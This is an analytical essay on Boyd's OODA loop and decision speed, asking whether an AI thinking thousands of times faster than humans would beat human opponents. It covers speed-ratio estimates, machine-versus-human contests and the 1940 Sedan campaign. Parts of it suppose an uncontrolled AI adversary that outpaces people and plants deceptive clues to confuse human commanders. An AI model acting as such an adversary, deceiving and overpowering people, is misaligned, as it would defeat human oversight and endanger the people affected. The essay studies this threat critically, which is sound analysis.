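# Decision speed in conflict and the case of an adversary that thinks much faster than humans

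## What the speed argument claims

Decision speed in conflict means how quickly one side can take in a situation, choose a response and carry it out, compared with its opponent. The best-known theory of why it matters comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who argued that a side with a quicker cycle of decisions can leave its opponent confused and unable to respond. An AI system might one day think thousands of times faster than people. Some writers on the dangers of AI argue that it would then have something like the advantage Boyd described, to a greater degree than any human army has had over another.

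### Boyd and the OODA loop

Boyd (1927–1997) taught air combat at the US Air Force's Fighter Weapons School in Nevada, where he had a standing $40 bet that he could get behind any challenger within 40 seconds. He retired as a colonel in 1975, read military history from the German tank commanders back to Sun Tzu, and turned the reading into a very long slide briefing, which Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). His model of conflict, the OODA loop, is a repeated cycle of four steps. A combatant observes by gathering information about the situation; orients by interpreting that information through experience, beliefs and expectations; decides what to do; and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. The opponent runs its own cycle at the same time.

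Suppose two pilots are circling each other. One rolls left, and the other takes this for the start of a left turn and begins to follow. If the first pilot has reversed direction by then, the follower is responding to a manoeuvre that is already over and has to start again from observation. Boyd called this getting inside the adversary's loop. Price (2023), in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, writes that the American forces usually understand it to mean that the slower side must keep re-observing and reorienting while the faster side holds the initiative. Boyd expected the slower side to end in confusion and disorder, but he thought this would take more than quickness. He aimed to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time", and the stretching included hiding one's own aircraft from sensors and distorting what the enemy could observe.

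Militaries call this relative quickness tempo, the rate at which one side completes effective actions compared with its opponent. NATO defines it similarly, and the Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) splits it into speed and timing. It gives the example of a dancer who has lost balance and may do better to stop and recover than to move faster. *Air Power and Maneuver Warfare* (1994), a study by van Creveld, Brower and Canby for the US Air Force, lists tempo as one of six elements of manoeuvre warfare, alongside surprise, flexibility, decentralised command, the combination of different arms, and the concentration of effort on a vital point. So even in manoeuvre warfare, the doctrine that took most from Boyd, a fast side needs to strike in the right place.

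This literature draws on two older ideas, friction and the fog of war, which writers usually trace to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Friction is the build-up of small delays, mistakes and breakdowns that makes simple things hard to do in war. The fog of war is commanders' uncertainty about the enemy and often about their own forces. In the introduction to Boyd's briefings, their editor, Grant Hammond, describes Boyd's method partly as gaining an advantage by causing friction for the other side.

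### The argument about machines

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Machines can think far faster than people.
2. In a conflict, the faster side gets inside the slower side's OODA loop.
3. A side whose loop the opponent has penetrated cannot respond effectively.
4. So a fast enough machine would win, even against opponents with greater resources.

The middle steps in the list come from Boyd and his military readers, and the first and last come from people who worry about AI systems that nobody controls. Military writers have already connected Boyd's loop with AI. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, describes the conventional view that teams of humans and machines will act faster than their opponents and gain a decisive advantage, but objects that this emphasis on speed ignores AI's limitations. A commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International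 Studies, RSIS (2025), asks whether AI could turn the loop into an automated process with near-instant responses. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, raises the concern that American forces have taken the idea too far, giving up "the reflection and adaptability of the circle for the velocity of the arrow". All three sources consider a human force with AI facing another human force, whereas the AI-risk version has no humans on one side.

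Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the fullest derivation of a speed ratio in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while they say even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, the transistor is 10⁹ / 10² = 10⁷ times faster. They then assume that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, which reduces the ratio to 10⁷ / 10³ = 10⁴. They conclude that a machine running on hardware that existed in 2025 could think 10,000 times faster than a human.

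The figure of a thousand steps is meant to be generous. It allows for a pulse whose strength changes at 999 points along its path, with each change depending on the one before. It leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that needed well over a thousand steps in series. They offer the number as a lower bound on what physics permits, and say explicitly that it is not a prediction of what it takes to simulate a neuron.

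The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a more vivid version in *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. (An intuition pump is a thought experiment that makes a conclusion easier to feel.) Critch keeps the whole factor of ten million, with no discount for the work of a spike. AI systems would then live through ten million subjective years in one calendar year, and people would look to them like plants or rocks. To convey this, Critch shows a slow-motion film of people who hardly seem to move. Readers discussed the film as slowed a hundredfold, but one of them calculated from the frame rates (shot at 1,300 a second, played at 50) that the figure was nearer 26. Either way, people already look frozen at a ratio at least a hundred thousand times smaller than the one the film illustrates.

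Critch had tried the comparison on about thirty people, roughly half of whom saw the film. Those who saw it spent longer thinking up ways things could go wrong. This is evidence that the film is persuasive, but it has no bearing on whether the ratio is right. Critch grants in the same discussion that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to be dangerous.

Other writers use far smaller numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a national security adviser facing a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. The country represents AI systems that run hundreds of times faster than humans, but Amodei assumes it takes only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, describes 300,000 copies of an AI researcher running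 at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year of human thinking every week.

At 10,000 times human speed, an adversary does as much thinking in one second as a human does in about 2.8 hours, and as much in one day as a human does in about 27 years.

| Source | Speed ratio | One second holds | One day holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 50 | 50 seconds | 7 weeks |
| Amodei, at the low end of "hundreds" | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | just over 3 months |
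| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years |
| Critch | 10,000,000 | 116 days | 27,000 years |

The largest of these figures is 200,000 times the smallest, partly because they count different things. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what physics would allow, while *AI 2027* describes how a company might choose to run its models.

Another LessWrong post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, disputes the comparison of transistors with neurons. A graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second, but it finishes nothing useful in one tick. On the chips the post describes, an efficient matrix multiplication (the basic operation of a language model) took at least 100 microseconds, and a typical model had to chain about 200 of them to produce one token, which is a word or a piece of one. At that rate, a token takes 20 milliseconds, or 20 million ticks, which cancels the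 entire factor of ten million. The model produces 50 tokens a second. In the comments, the post's author estimated that the machine writes about twenty times faster than a person, at 20 words a second against perhaps one for a fast typist.

Those numbers describe hardware from about 2024 and are out of date. The method is still the better one for describing existing machines, since it counts finished steps of thought, but it is weaker evidence against a claim about what is possible. One commenter calculated that chips with a dedicated circuit for every connection in a model could run it about a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. The author replied that hardware on that scale would be so large that the speed of light would limit its clock speed. Neither established the maximum possible speed. It seems fair to say that the first premise is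 true in principle, but that nobody knows the right number to put in it.

The exact speed ratio may matter less than one would think. A reader of Critch's post imagined a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side gets only four days for each year the other side gets. At that ratio, roughly 100, it is already hard to imagine the slow side winning. But the example limits action as well as thought, since the slow side has only four days to think and move its troops while its opponent has a full year.

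### Three meanings of "faster"

"Faster" can mean a shorter reaction time, more subjective thinking time or a higher action rate, and the strength of the argument depends on how well it handles the differences.

Reaction time is the delay between an event and the first response to it. A fly escapes a swatting hand because its reaction time is short, which doesn't require it to out-think the person.

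Subjective thinking time is the amount of thought a mind completes in a given stretch of clock time, expressed as the time a human would need for it. The table converts this quantity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has it in mind when he describes a "speed superintelligence", a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Another commenter on Critch's post gives the example of a conversation in which a fast enough AI system could consider each sentence from several angles and look up the facts online before speaking. The human would notice only an immediate answer, which would come no sooner than a glib person's but would have hours of subjective thinking time behind it.

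Action rate is the number of effective actions a side can carry out per unit of clock time. A side can have a high action rate without thinking quickly. An AI system holding a thousand conversations at once, each at an ordinary human pace, acts at a very high rate because many copies of it are working.

Chess shows why acting more often differs from thinking longer before each action. Van Creveld and colleagues compare the side with the slower loop to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's. That player's position is hopeless, because White, the faster side, can attack the king with one move and capture it with the next, however skilled Black is. Suppose instead that the normal rules apply, but White has a year to think about each move and Black has a minute. White will probably play much better, but Black still gets to answer every attack, and the extra thought will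 not save White from a position that is already lost against correct play. More thought can at most find the best legal move, whereas two moves in a row let White do things that no single legal move could.

The numbered argument shifts from one of these to another. Its first premise is about thinking time, which is all that ratios of transistors to neurons can show. Getting inside an opponent's loop, as Boyd and van Creveld describe it, means completing actions before the opponent can answer them, which requires a higher action rate. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that thinking time is what limits the action rate. Critch conflates thinking and acting by asking readers to imagine AI systems making "decisions and actions" ten million times faster than people. A commenter asked whether the actions would also be ten million times faster, pointing out that motors become hard to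 control below a certain timescale and that signals between distant places travel no faster than light.

The argument needs a further premise, that thinking takes up most of the time between moves, and this is true only in some conflicts. When two sides fight by writing and sending software, thought may well be most of the delay, so a faster mind gets extra moves. When the next move is a convoy that takes three days to arrive, a faster mind can think much more about where to send it during those days, but it doesn't get extra moves.

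## How a faster loop is supposed to paralyse an opponent

Boyd expected the slower side to stop making sensible moves, as well as making fewer of them. A chess player who gets half as many turns as the opponent can still play each one sensibly, but will lose anyway. In Boyd's account, the slower side's commanders would still have forces but could not issue orders that fitted the situation in time. This is command paralysis, and eventually the force would disintegrate. The claim is about minds and organisations, so it needs different evidence from the claim that more moves beat fewer.

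### From an aeroplane to a theory of conflict

The idea grew out of a 1970s US Air Force competition between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. Boyd's charts of how well an aircraft can gain energy, meaning speed and height, predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), an edition of Boyd's briefings, attributes the result to transition rate, or how quickly an aircraft passes from one manoeuvre to the next. A pilot needs to lose energy as well as gain it, and to switch quickly between the two. Boyd called such a switch a fast transient.

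In a short briefing on air combat, Boyd generalised from dogfights to all conflict. He wrote that the side with the faster tempo will appear ambiguous to its adversaries and "thereby generate confusion and disorder". Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010), a post on a website about Boyd's ideas, remarks on how much he broadened his claim from one chart to the next.

In *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd's main briefing, the attacker changes the situation often and unpredictably. On one slide, which Chet Richards discusses in *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020), Boyd tells combatants to act "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity" than the enemy, so speed is only part of the method. Suppose a general hears at noon that enemy tanks have crossed a river near a village, and sends the reserve there. By evening the tanks are twenty miles further on and a second column has appeared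 to the south. The noon report was accurate and the order was reasonable, but the reserve is now on the wrong road. The general has to reassess the battle with worse information and fewer troops available. Boyd expected an adversary in this position to "over or under react".

According to Osinga, who wrote the introduction to the briefings, a late or mistaken response leaves a force worse placed for the next event, so errors compound. The attacker therefore needs only an early advantage and some way to stop the opponent from recovering. Fear makes this worse, because the opponent faces what Boyd called "a welter of threatening events" and not merely puzzling ones. Units lose touch with headquarters and with each other, and begin to act on their own guesses. The final stage is collapse, although Osinga points out that Boyd was just as content with many isolated remnants, which the attacker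 would still have to mop up later.

Boyd gave a more abstract reason for expecting disorder in his essay *Destruction and Creation* (1976). People understand the world through concepts, which also guide what they look at. Boyd argued that if people keep refining a concept from the inside, it drifts further from reality, and the only remedy is to break it up and build a new one with material from outside. It would follow that an attacker can do as much harm by cutting an opponent off from fresh information as by moving quickly. Boyd drew support from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics, but none of them supports his argument. Gödel's theorem, for example, is about formal systems that contain arithmetic and implies nothing about how a commander understands a battle. The psychological claim may still be right, but only evidence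 about people in conflict could show that.

### How orientation took over from speed

Boyd's early versions of the loop mainly emphasised speed. The Australian writer Stephen Robinson writes in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* that Boyd still called it an "observation-decision-action loop" in a 1978 briefing, with no separate step for orientation. Boyd did not draw the loop until 1995, two years before he died, and the drawing surprised people who knew it only as four steps in a circle. Orientation is at the centre and includes a person's genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and new information, along with the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. An arrow runs straight from orientation to action, bypassing the decision step. Richards says that Boyd expected most actions in a conflict to take this route.

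Dean Lenane, a car-parts executive who applies Boyd's ideas to business, gives an example from the Second World War in *The Long Slow OODA Loop*. American Corsair pilots knew that a Japanese Zero could not turn well to the right in a fast dive. A Corsair pilot with a Zero behind him turned right without deliberating, let it go past and came in behind it. He could react quickly because other people had done the thinking beforehand. On this account, preparation can substitute for fast thinking, at least against moves that somebody has foreseen.

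Disorientation doesn't always require speed, either. Lenane's best example is the 1972 world chess championship, in which Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky took alternate turns. Fischer lost the first game and forfeited the second in a dispute over cameras. He then insisted on playing the third in a small room without an audience, and won it. Later he played an opening that he had publicly criticised. Spassky was badly rattled for weeks. Lenane admits that people still argue about whether Fischer was calculating or unwell, and Fischer was also playing superb chess, so the episode can't prove much about disorientation as a method. But it does show an expert losing his composure against an opponent who had no advantage in action rate.

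Sometimes a slower tempo is an advantage. Richards cites insurgents who drag out a war, and a study in which car makers shortened total design time by delaying decisions until they would not need to revisit them. Greenwood and Hoffman, both retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, argue in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on identifying the right problem, and they propose a separate model for strategy.

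Boyd's later account is more believable than his earlier one, but harder to test. Nearly everyone would agree that the side that understands events better tends to win. The claim is informative only if someone can tell before the fight which side has the better understanding.

### The Sabre and the MiG

The air war in Korea was for decades the leading evidence for the loop, and the early version of the idea made a testable claim about it. The American F-86 Sabre and the Soviet-built MiG-15 were roughly equal on paper, and the MiG climbed and accelerated better. Yet the US air command in the region reported that Sabres had shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre lost, and in 1978 Boyd told an audience that the ratio was 11 to 1. Boyd, who had flown Sabres in Korea, did not think that better training could account for the difference. He credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which gave its pilot a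 better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let it change manoeuvre faster. In his account, these advantages let American pilots complete their loops sooner, and their opponents became disoriented as they tried to keep up.

Historians have since lowered the estimate from 10:1. Robinson, who repeated the 10:1 figure in a 2021 book and later withdrew it, collects their estimates. Kenneth Werrell arrived at 8.2:1. Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, who trust records of equipment losses more than pilots' claims, estimate about 5.8:1 overall. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver gives the lowest estimate, between 1.1:1 and 1.5:1. Cleaver says that the Air Force did not count a damaged Sabre as a combat loss if it reached its base, even if it never flew again. By 1952 the Air Force was also accepting gun-camera film as proof of a kill when the film did not show the MiG going down. Another historian, Michael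 Napier, declined to offer a corrected ratio.

The breakdown by opponent weakens Boyd's explanation more than the lower total does. Dildy and Thompson give the Sabres a ratio of only 1.4:1 against two elite Soviet formations, the 303rd and 324th Fighter Aviation Divisions, but 9.07:1 against all other MiG units. The Sabre had a bubble canopy and hydraulic controls against both groups. Even allowing for improvements to the aircraft during the war, these features can hardly explain a more than sixfold difference, whereas the skill of the opposing pilots can. The canopy and controls might account for some of the small advantage over the elite divisions. But the Soviet government was hiding its part in the war and forbade its pilots to fly over the sea, so damaged Sabres could escape by crossing the coast, which would have raised the American ratio.

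A 1955 report from the University of Chicago found that the Air Force had credited many kills to Sabre pilots who had not opened fire, because the MiG pilot had lost control and crashed or bailed out. At very high speed the MiG could flip over and enter a dangerous spin, which Russian pilots called *valezhka*. Robinson attributes the spin to a design flaw and thinks it probably explains many of these cases. He is probably right, but a pilot who lost control with a Sabre behind him may also have panicked, as Boyd would predict, and a record of the crash is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

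The ambushes near airfields are less ambiguous, because a pilot attacked during takeoff or landing has not lost a contest of decision cycles. Sabre pilots waited above Chinese bases to catch MiGs at these moments. The Russian historian Igor Seidov attributes almost half the MiG losses of two Soviet divisions between January and August 1952 to such attacks. These divisions had just replaced the two elite ones, and because the Soviet command rotated entire units at a time, the newcomers had no veterans to learn from.

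Boyd saw little of the harder fighting. By the time he arrived in late March 1953, there were more Sabres, and the remaining Soviet pilots were avoiding combat. He flew 29 missions, compared with about 100 in a normal tour. A year earlier, the American ace James Jabara had told a British audience that each side was losing about one jet for every jet it shot down.

In the early 1980s Roger Spiller, a professor at the US Army's staff college, wrote a critique that questioned the Korean War data behind the OODA loop. Boyd wrote in the margin of his copy that the loop had come from anomalies in the development and flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17. Ian Brown reproduces the note in *Opportunity Lost* (2021) as proof that Robinson, and many writers before him, had the loop's origin wrong.

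The note is good evidence of where Boyd thought the idea had come from. It doesn't make Korea good evidence that the idea is true, though Korea had been his most prominent example only a few years before. The prototype tests don't establish the idea either. They showed that an aircraft with quick transitions is a better dogfighter, but not what happens in the mind of a pilot who is losing to one.

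### Whether armies have loops at all

The British officer Jim Storr, whom Richards quotes, argued that there is no OODA loop and that the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle is "deeply flawed". He calculated that a division, an army formation of many thousands of soldiers, would take at least 36 hours to go round the loop once, with at least 12 hours for planning and apparently 24 for carrying out the operation. Divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster than that because an army does not wait until it has finished acting before it observes again. It observes, orients and acts all the time, and its commanders make decisions now and then as a result.

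If Storr is right, the slower army can observe while it acts and change an order halfway through, so there is no closed interval for a faster opponent to use. A faster opponent can still exploit the delay between an event and a suitable response, but that is a more modest advantage than the one in the popular version of Boyd's theory.

Richards accepts most of Storr's criticism but denies that it applies to Boyd. In Boyd's 1995 drawing, orientation never stops and can set off an action at any moment, which is close to what Storr says armies do. Richards adds that Boyd never drew the simple circle and never described the loop as a sequence in any of his presentations. Yet Richards also says that for about twenty years Boyd informally described the loop during his briefings much as the circle shows it. These two statements can hardly both be true. Storr was criticising an idea that Boyd's audiences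 had heard from Boyd, even if Boyd later moved beyond it.

Richards's defence also comes close to making the theory true by definition, because it makes paralysis part of what getting inside the loop means. He writes that anyone who can produce panic, paralysis and collapse is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws the loop. A testable version would separate cause from effect by saying that commanders give worse orders when the other side keeps changing the situation faster than they can understand it. For this Richards cites the samurai Miyamoto Musashi, who observed that a sudden change produces confusion or shock, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who describes freezing as an automatic response to threat. Both effects are plausible in one person, perhaps for a few seconds. But a headquarters has dozens of people, who will not all freeze together, and it would have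 to stay confused for days for the theory to hold.

Boyd relied on military history for his evidence of paralysis on that scale, and Robinson's wider attack, in *The Blind Strategist* (2021), is on that history. Boyd had learned about German armoured warfare largely from the memoirs of German generals and from the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart, and Robinson argues that the generals and Liddell Hart were dishonest. German armies had in fact aimed to encircle the enemy and destroy him in battle, and any paralysis was a by-product. Boyd met two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, at conferences in 1979 and 1980. They contradicted much of what he believed about their methods, but Robinson says he went on as before.

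Brown replies that Robinson judged Boyd's response to those conferences from a 1978 version of *Patterns of Conflict*, which predates them. The Marine Corps archive holds 33 versions of the *Patterns* slides, several of them later than the conferences, and 44 versions of Boyd's other briefings, all from after 1980. Brown also has recordings of Boyd talking about Liddell Hart. Boyd told congressional staff around 1986 that Liddell Hart's best-known book was "garbage", and in a 1989 briefing he mentioned Liddell Hart six times and Sun Tzu 37 times.

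This refutes the accusation that Boyd deceived his audiences on purpose. But Boyd could have revised his slides dozens of times without changing them on the point in dispute, and Brown concedes that the Germans' answers raise valid questions about the theory. The historian Rob Ehlers, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, takes a position between Robinson's and Brown's. He thinks that Boyd did refuse to change many of his views and that disruption was usually a bonus of rapid movement, not its purpose. He also thinks that Robinson rejects a useful account of how speed and surprise put an enemy at a disadvantage. Ehlers's view seems about right. Evidence of command paralysis therefore has to come from the campaigns themselves, above all France in 1940.

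### Contests against faster machines

Games and simulated dogfights between people and machines make the mechanism easier to see, because anyone can watch how the human loses. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a competition called the AlphaDogfight Trials with five simulated gun fights. An experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in a virtual-reality headset flew against a program from a small company, Heron Systems, and the program won all five. It knew exactly where the human's aircraft was at every moment, which no real sensor can guarantee. It tended to fly straight at its opponent and fire in the brief instant when the two aircraft faced each other, a shot that human pilots don't practise against each other because of the risk of collision. The pilot changed tactics as the fights went on and survived longest in the last one, so he was still observing and adapting when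 he lost to the program's better aim.

DARPA and the Air Force have since put similar software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over. The flights showed that such software can fly close combat safely, but officials would not say which side had won when they announced the flights in April 2024, so outsiders learned little about the software's advantage. The programme had needed 21 flights over about ten months, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software in that time. The aircraft could react in a fraction of a second, but engineers improved its orientation, in Boyd's sense, between flights and at human speed.

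The strategy game StarCraft II separates reaction time from action rate more clearly. Two players build and command armies without taking turns, and each can see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than Komincz's 390, and reacted after about 350 milliseconds, no faster than a person. DeepMind presented these figures as evidence that AlphaStar had won by better judgement.

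Many players were unconvinced, because the averages hid short bursts of much faster play. In battle AlphaStar could exceed 1,000 actions a minute, almost none of them wasted, while a professional's total includes many repeated clicks. It used the bursts to attack from several sides at once and to pull back each damaged unit just before it would have died. It could also see everything visible to its forces at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map.

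DeepMind later required AlphaStar to use a camera and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Under these limits it still ranked above 99.8 per cent of the players on the game's official ladder in October 2019, so its judgement was good enough to beat nearly everyone without a superhuman action rate. The January victories are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many AlphaStar would have won without the bursts.

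Komincz did win one game that January, an exhibition match against a version of AlphaStar that already had to use the camera. He flew a transport carrying two strong units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar brought its whole army home to deal with them. He withdrew, the army marched out, and he came back. While the army went back and forth, he built the force that won the game. He had noticed what the program would always respond to, and used this to make its responses irrelevant. This game resembles Boyd's mechanism more than any of the other contests do, and it was the human who used the mechanism against the program.

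In the other contests, the humans seem to have lost because the machine was more precise and, in StarCraft, because it could act faster in short bursts. The sample is tiny, and nobody measured how confused the players were. The contests do show that a fast machine can win without paralysing its opponent, but they could not have shown an organisation collapsing, even if Boyd was right about that, because a lone player has no subordinates who might lose touch or stop trusting orders.

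### What kind of opponent can be paralysed

Boyd's mechanism works only if the slower side needs to respond to each move. A garrison with thick walls and plenty of food can ignore most of what happens outside. So can insurgents who are content to wait for years, which is why a slow tempo suits them. A general with one reserve and an open flank has to respond, and loses ground with every hour of delay.

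The slower side also has to notice the moves to be confused by them, so extreme speed may be a disadvantage. At 10,000 times human speed, a deception that would take a person one minute is over in six milliseconds. Human commanders would not see it, so they would not send reserves in response. To confuse them, an AI system would have to leave each false sign in place long enough for them to see it, believe it and issue orders, so the deception would run at human speed. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes such a deception, in which one side spends a long time planting clues that it will attack at one point while it prepares to strike at another. The AI system's extra subjective thinking time would help it a great deal in choosing the clues. A machine that acted too fast for people to follow might still beat them, but it would do so by finishing before they responded,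 as in the chess game with two moves in a row.

The opponent must also be capable of confusion. Boyd had in mind people who feel fear and have to trust each other's reports. An automatic defence has no morale to break, though an enemy who learns its predictable behaviour can exploit it, as Komincz did. The faster side must also understand events better than its opponent does, because if it misreads them, it only makes its mistakes sooner.

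The faster side also has to turn the confusion into a lasting advantage before the opponent recovers. In Lenane's account, Spassky had regained his composure by about the eleventh game, but by then Fischer was too far ahead to catch.

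## The Fall of France in 1940 as a test of paralysis

Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on 10 May 1940, and six weeks later France was out of the war. The Allies had begun with more divisions, 151 to Germany's 135 by Shuster's count in *Trying Not to Lose It* (2023), and the best French tanks had thicker armour and heavier guns than any German tank they met. Boyd relied on this campaign, which is still the best candidate for a case in which a faster army paralysed a slower one. Liddell Hart thought the French "mentally unfit to cope with the new tempo", but in *Time for a Rethink?* Robinson (2024) argues against this view.

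The Allies expected the main German attack to cross the plains of central Belgium, and sent their best troops there. One German army group attacked there as a diversion. The strongest tank force went further south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, to cross the river Meuse around the French town of Sedan and drive west to the sea behind the Allied armies. It reached the Channel on 20 May and cut them off. The French had their best chances to stop it between 12 and 15 May, and historians have reconstructed those days almost hour by hour.

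### Four days at Sedan

The three panzer (tank) divisions that attacked at Sedan under General Heinz Guderian reached the Meuse 57 hours after setting out. The French general staff had assumed that an attack through the Ardennes would take about two weeks. In a 1938 exercise, the French general Gaston Prételat had allowed the attackers only 60 hours, and the simulated defence collapsed so badly that officers doubted whether to publish the result. Charles Huntziger, whose Second Army held the Sedan sector, still said on 7 May 1940 that he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there, according to *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, an article on the military-history website Weapons and Warfare.

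German aircraft bombed the French positions for eight hours on 13 May. They destroyed no bunkers by direct hits and caused only 56 casualties, but they terrified the defenders and cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open. Infantry began crossing in rubber boats at about 4 p.m. At one crossing point French shells destroyed 81 of the 96 boats, and a division's assault failed except for that of eleven men under Sergeant Walter Rubarth. They knocked out seven bunkers on their own initiative, and other troops followed them through the gap.

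At about seven that evening, someone passed on a French artillery observer's report incorrectly, and a rumour spread that German tanks were approaching Bulson, a village behind the front. Most of the 55th Infantry Division fled, leaving its heavy weapons behind. The first German tank crossed the river about twelve hours later. The soldiers fled from a move the enemy had not yet made, which fits awkwardly with a theory about opponents who move too fast. But much of the rest resembles Boyd's account, because frightened men who had lost touch with headquarters acted on guesses. In *Case Yellow*, Porch (2022) draws on the records of a secret post-war committee that investigated such withdrawals. He points out that panics are common in war, and that this one was critical because of its strategic consequences.

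At 7 p.m. that evening, General Lafontaine, the division's commander, received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack. Weapons and Warfare puts his order to attack nine hours later, at about four in the morning, and another reconstruction puts it at five. Retreating soldiers had clogged the roads and communications were poor. Lafontaine also believed in careful preparation and wanted an order from his corps commander, whom he spent part of the night trying to find.

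One of Lafontaine's two columns finally moved off at 7.30 a.m. It took 75 minutes to cover the last two kilometres to the ridge at Bulson, and found that German tanks had arrived a few minutes earlier. The French did well at first, reducing one German company to a single working tank, which its crew then drove back and forth behind the ridge to make it look like many. But more German guns and tanks kept arriving, and by 10.45 a.m. the French column had about ten of its forty tanks left. Lafontaine ordered a retreat just as his second column reached its starting line.

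Behind him the French were assembling a much stronger force of about 300 tanks under General Flavigny. According to *Second Army Attempts an Operational Counterattack*, an unsigned account from Weapons and Warfare, at 5 a.m. on 14 May Flavigny told General Brocard, commander of the 3rd Armoured Division, to attack that morning. Brocard thought he had misheard the date. He needed five or six hours to refuel, two or three to reach the starting position, and two or three to refuel again, because his heaviest tanks could run for only about two hours over difficult ground. The force was ready at 5.30 p.m.

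By then two of Guderian's three divisions had turned west. One of them had exposed its flank and reported that it was out of fuel and ammunition, and the third division was still held up further back. Only an infantry regiment stood between Flavigny and the bridges. But all day he had met fleeing soldiers with stories of hundreds or thousands of tanks, and he had lost confidence in Brocard's division. He called off the attack and scattered his tanks in groups of three along 20 kilometres of front to block the roads. After the war he explained that he had "wished to avoid disaster".

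Huntziger spent that night moving his headquarters about 50 kilometres further back. The next morning General Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, telephoned to demand the attack, and Huntziger ordered it at 8 a.m. The French then had to collect the tanks they had just scattered. Some commanders did not know where theirs were, and most of the radios had flat batteries. Flavigny postponed the attack from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. and then to 6.30 p.m., and cancelled it at 6.15 p.m. Two companies of heavy tanks never got the message. They advanced while German shells bounced off their armour, realised they were alone, and turned back after losing two tanks.

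| Task | Start | End | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans, from the first boats to the first tank across the river | about 16:00, 13 May | 07:20, 14 May | about 15 |
| Lafontaine, from receiving troops to ordering an attack | 19:00, 13 May | 04:00 to 05:00, 14 May | 9 to 10 |
| Flavigny, from meeting Brocard to being ready to attack | 05:00, 14 May | 17:30, 14 May | 12½ |
| Flavigny, from Huntziger's order to his own cancellation | 08:00, 15 May | 18:15, 15 May | about 10 |

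The longest delay in the table was on the German side. Guderian's engineers did not finish a bridge until about one in the morning, and hours more passed before a tank used it. But during those hours his infantry kept attacking, while Lafontaine's troops waited. Colonel Hermann Balck, whom Boyd would meet some forty years later, had his regiment on the high ground beyond the river by nightfall.

Flavigny's first attempt is harder to explain by slowness. By Brocard's estimate, he could have been ready between 2 p.m. and 5 p.m., so muddle delayed him by at most a few hours. The delay helped, because the force was ready just when the Germans were most exposed. Flavigny lost the opportunity by cancelling the attack. This is the clearest instance of command paralysis in the campaign, since he had the forces but gave an order that did not fit the situation. The paralysis came from fear and bad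 information, at a moment when the enemy in front of him was weak and hardly moving against him.

### Waiting for orders

French officers had trained for what they called methodical battle. In *Au contact*, Passmore (2026) traces this doctrine to a 1921 army instruction, which reflected the lessons the generals drew from the First World War. Senior commanders were to direct the fighting, and troops were to attack in short, planned bounds behind artillery fire. If the enemy broke through, they were to seal the breach (*colmater*) before counterattacking. This had worked in 1918, when attackers on foot tired and outran their supplies before they could get far. French generals in 1940 expected the German advance to lose force in the same way.

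Huntziger's order of 14 May followed the doctrine of sealing a breach and then counterattacking, and gave both jobs to Flavigny. Sealing off the German advance meant spreading troops along a line, while attacking it meant concentrating them at one point. Robinson defends the doctrine by pointing out that the Red Army at Stalingrad and the Americans in the Battle of the Bulge also sealed breaches and then counterattacked. Those armies had enough troops to do both. Flavigny spread his troops so thoroughly along the line that he could no longer concentrate them for an attack.

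An army that controls everything from above needs good communications, and the French had neglected theirs. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* reports that they spent 0.15 per cent of the army's budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. The Germans had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators, according to the German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, whose 1995 account is the official German history of the campaign. HistoryNet's review of the book, *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, summarises his finding that German units usually acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. The French figure seems too high for Lafontaine but is about right for Brocard's division, which received its first order to move up at 4 p.m. on 12 May and was ready to attack 49½ hours later.

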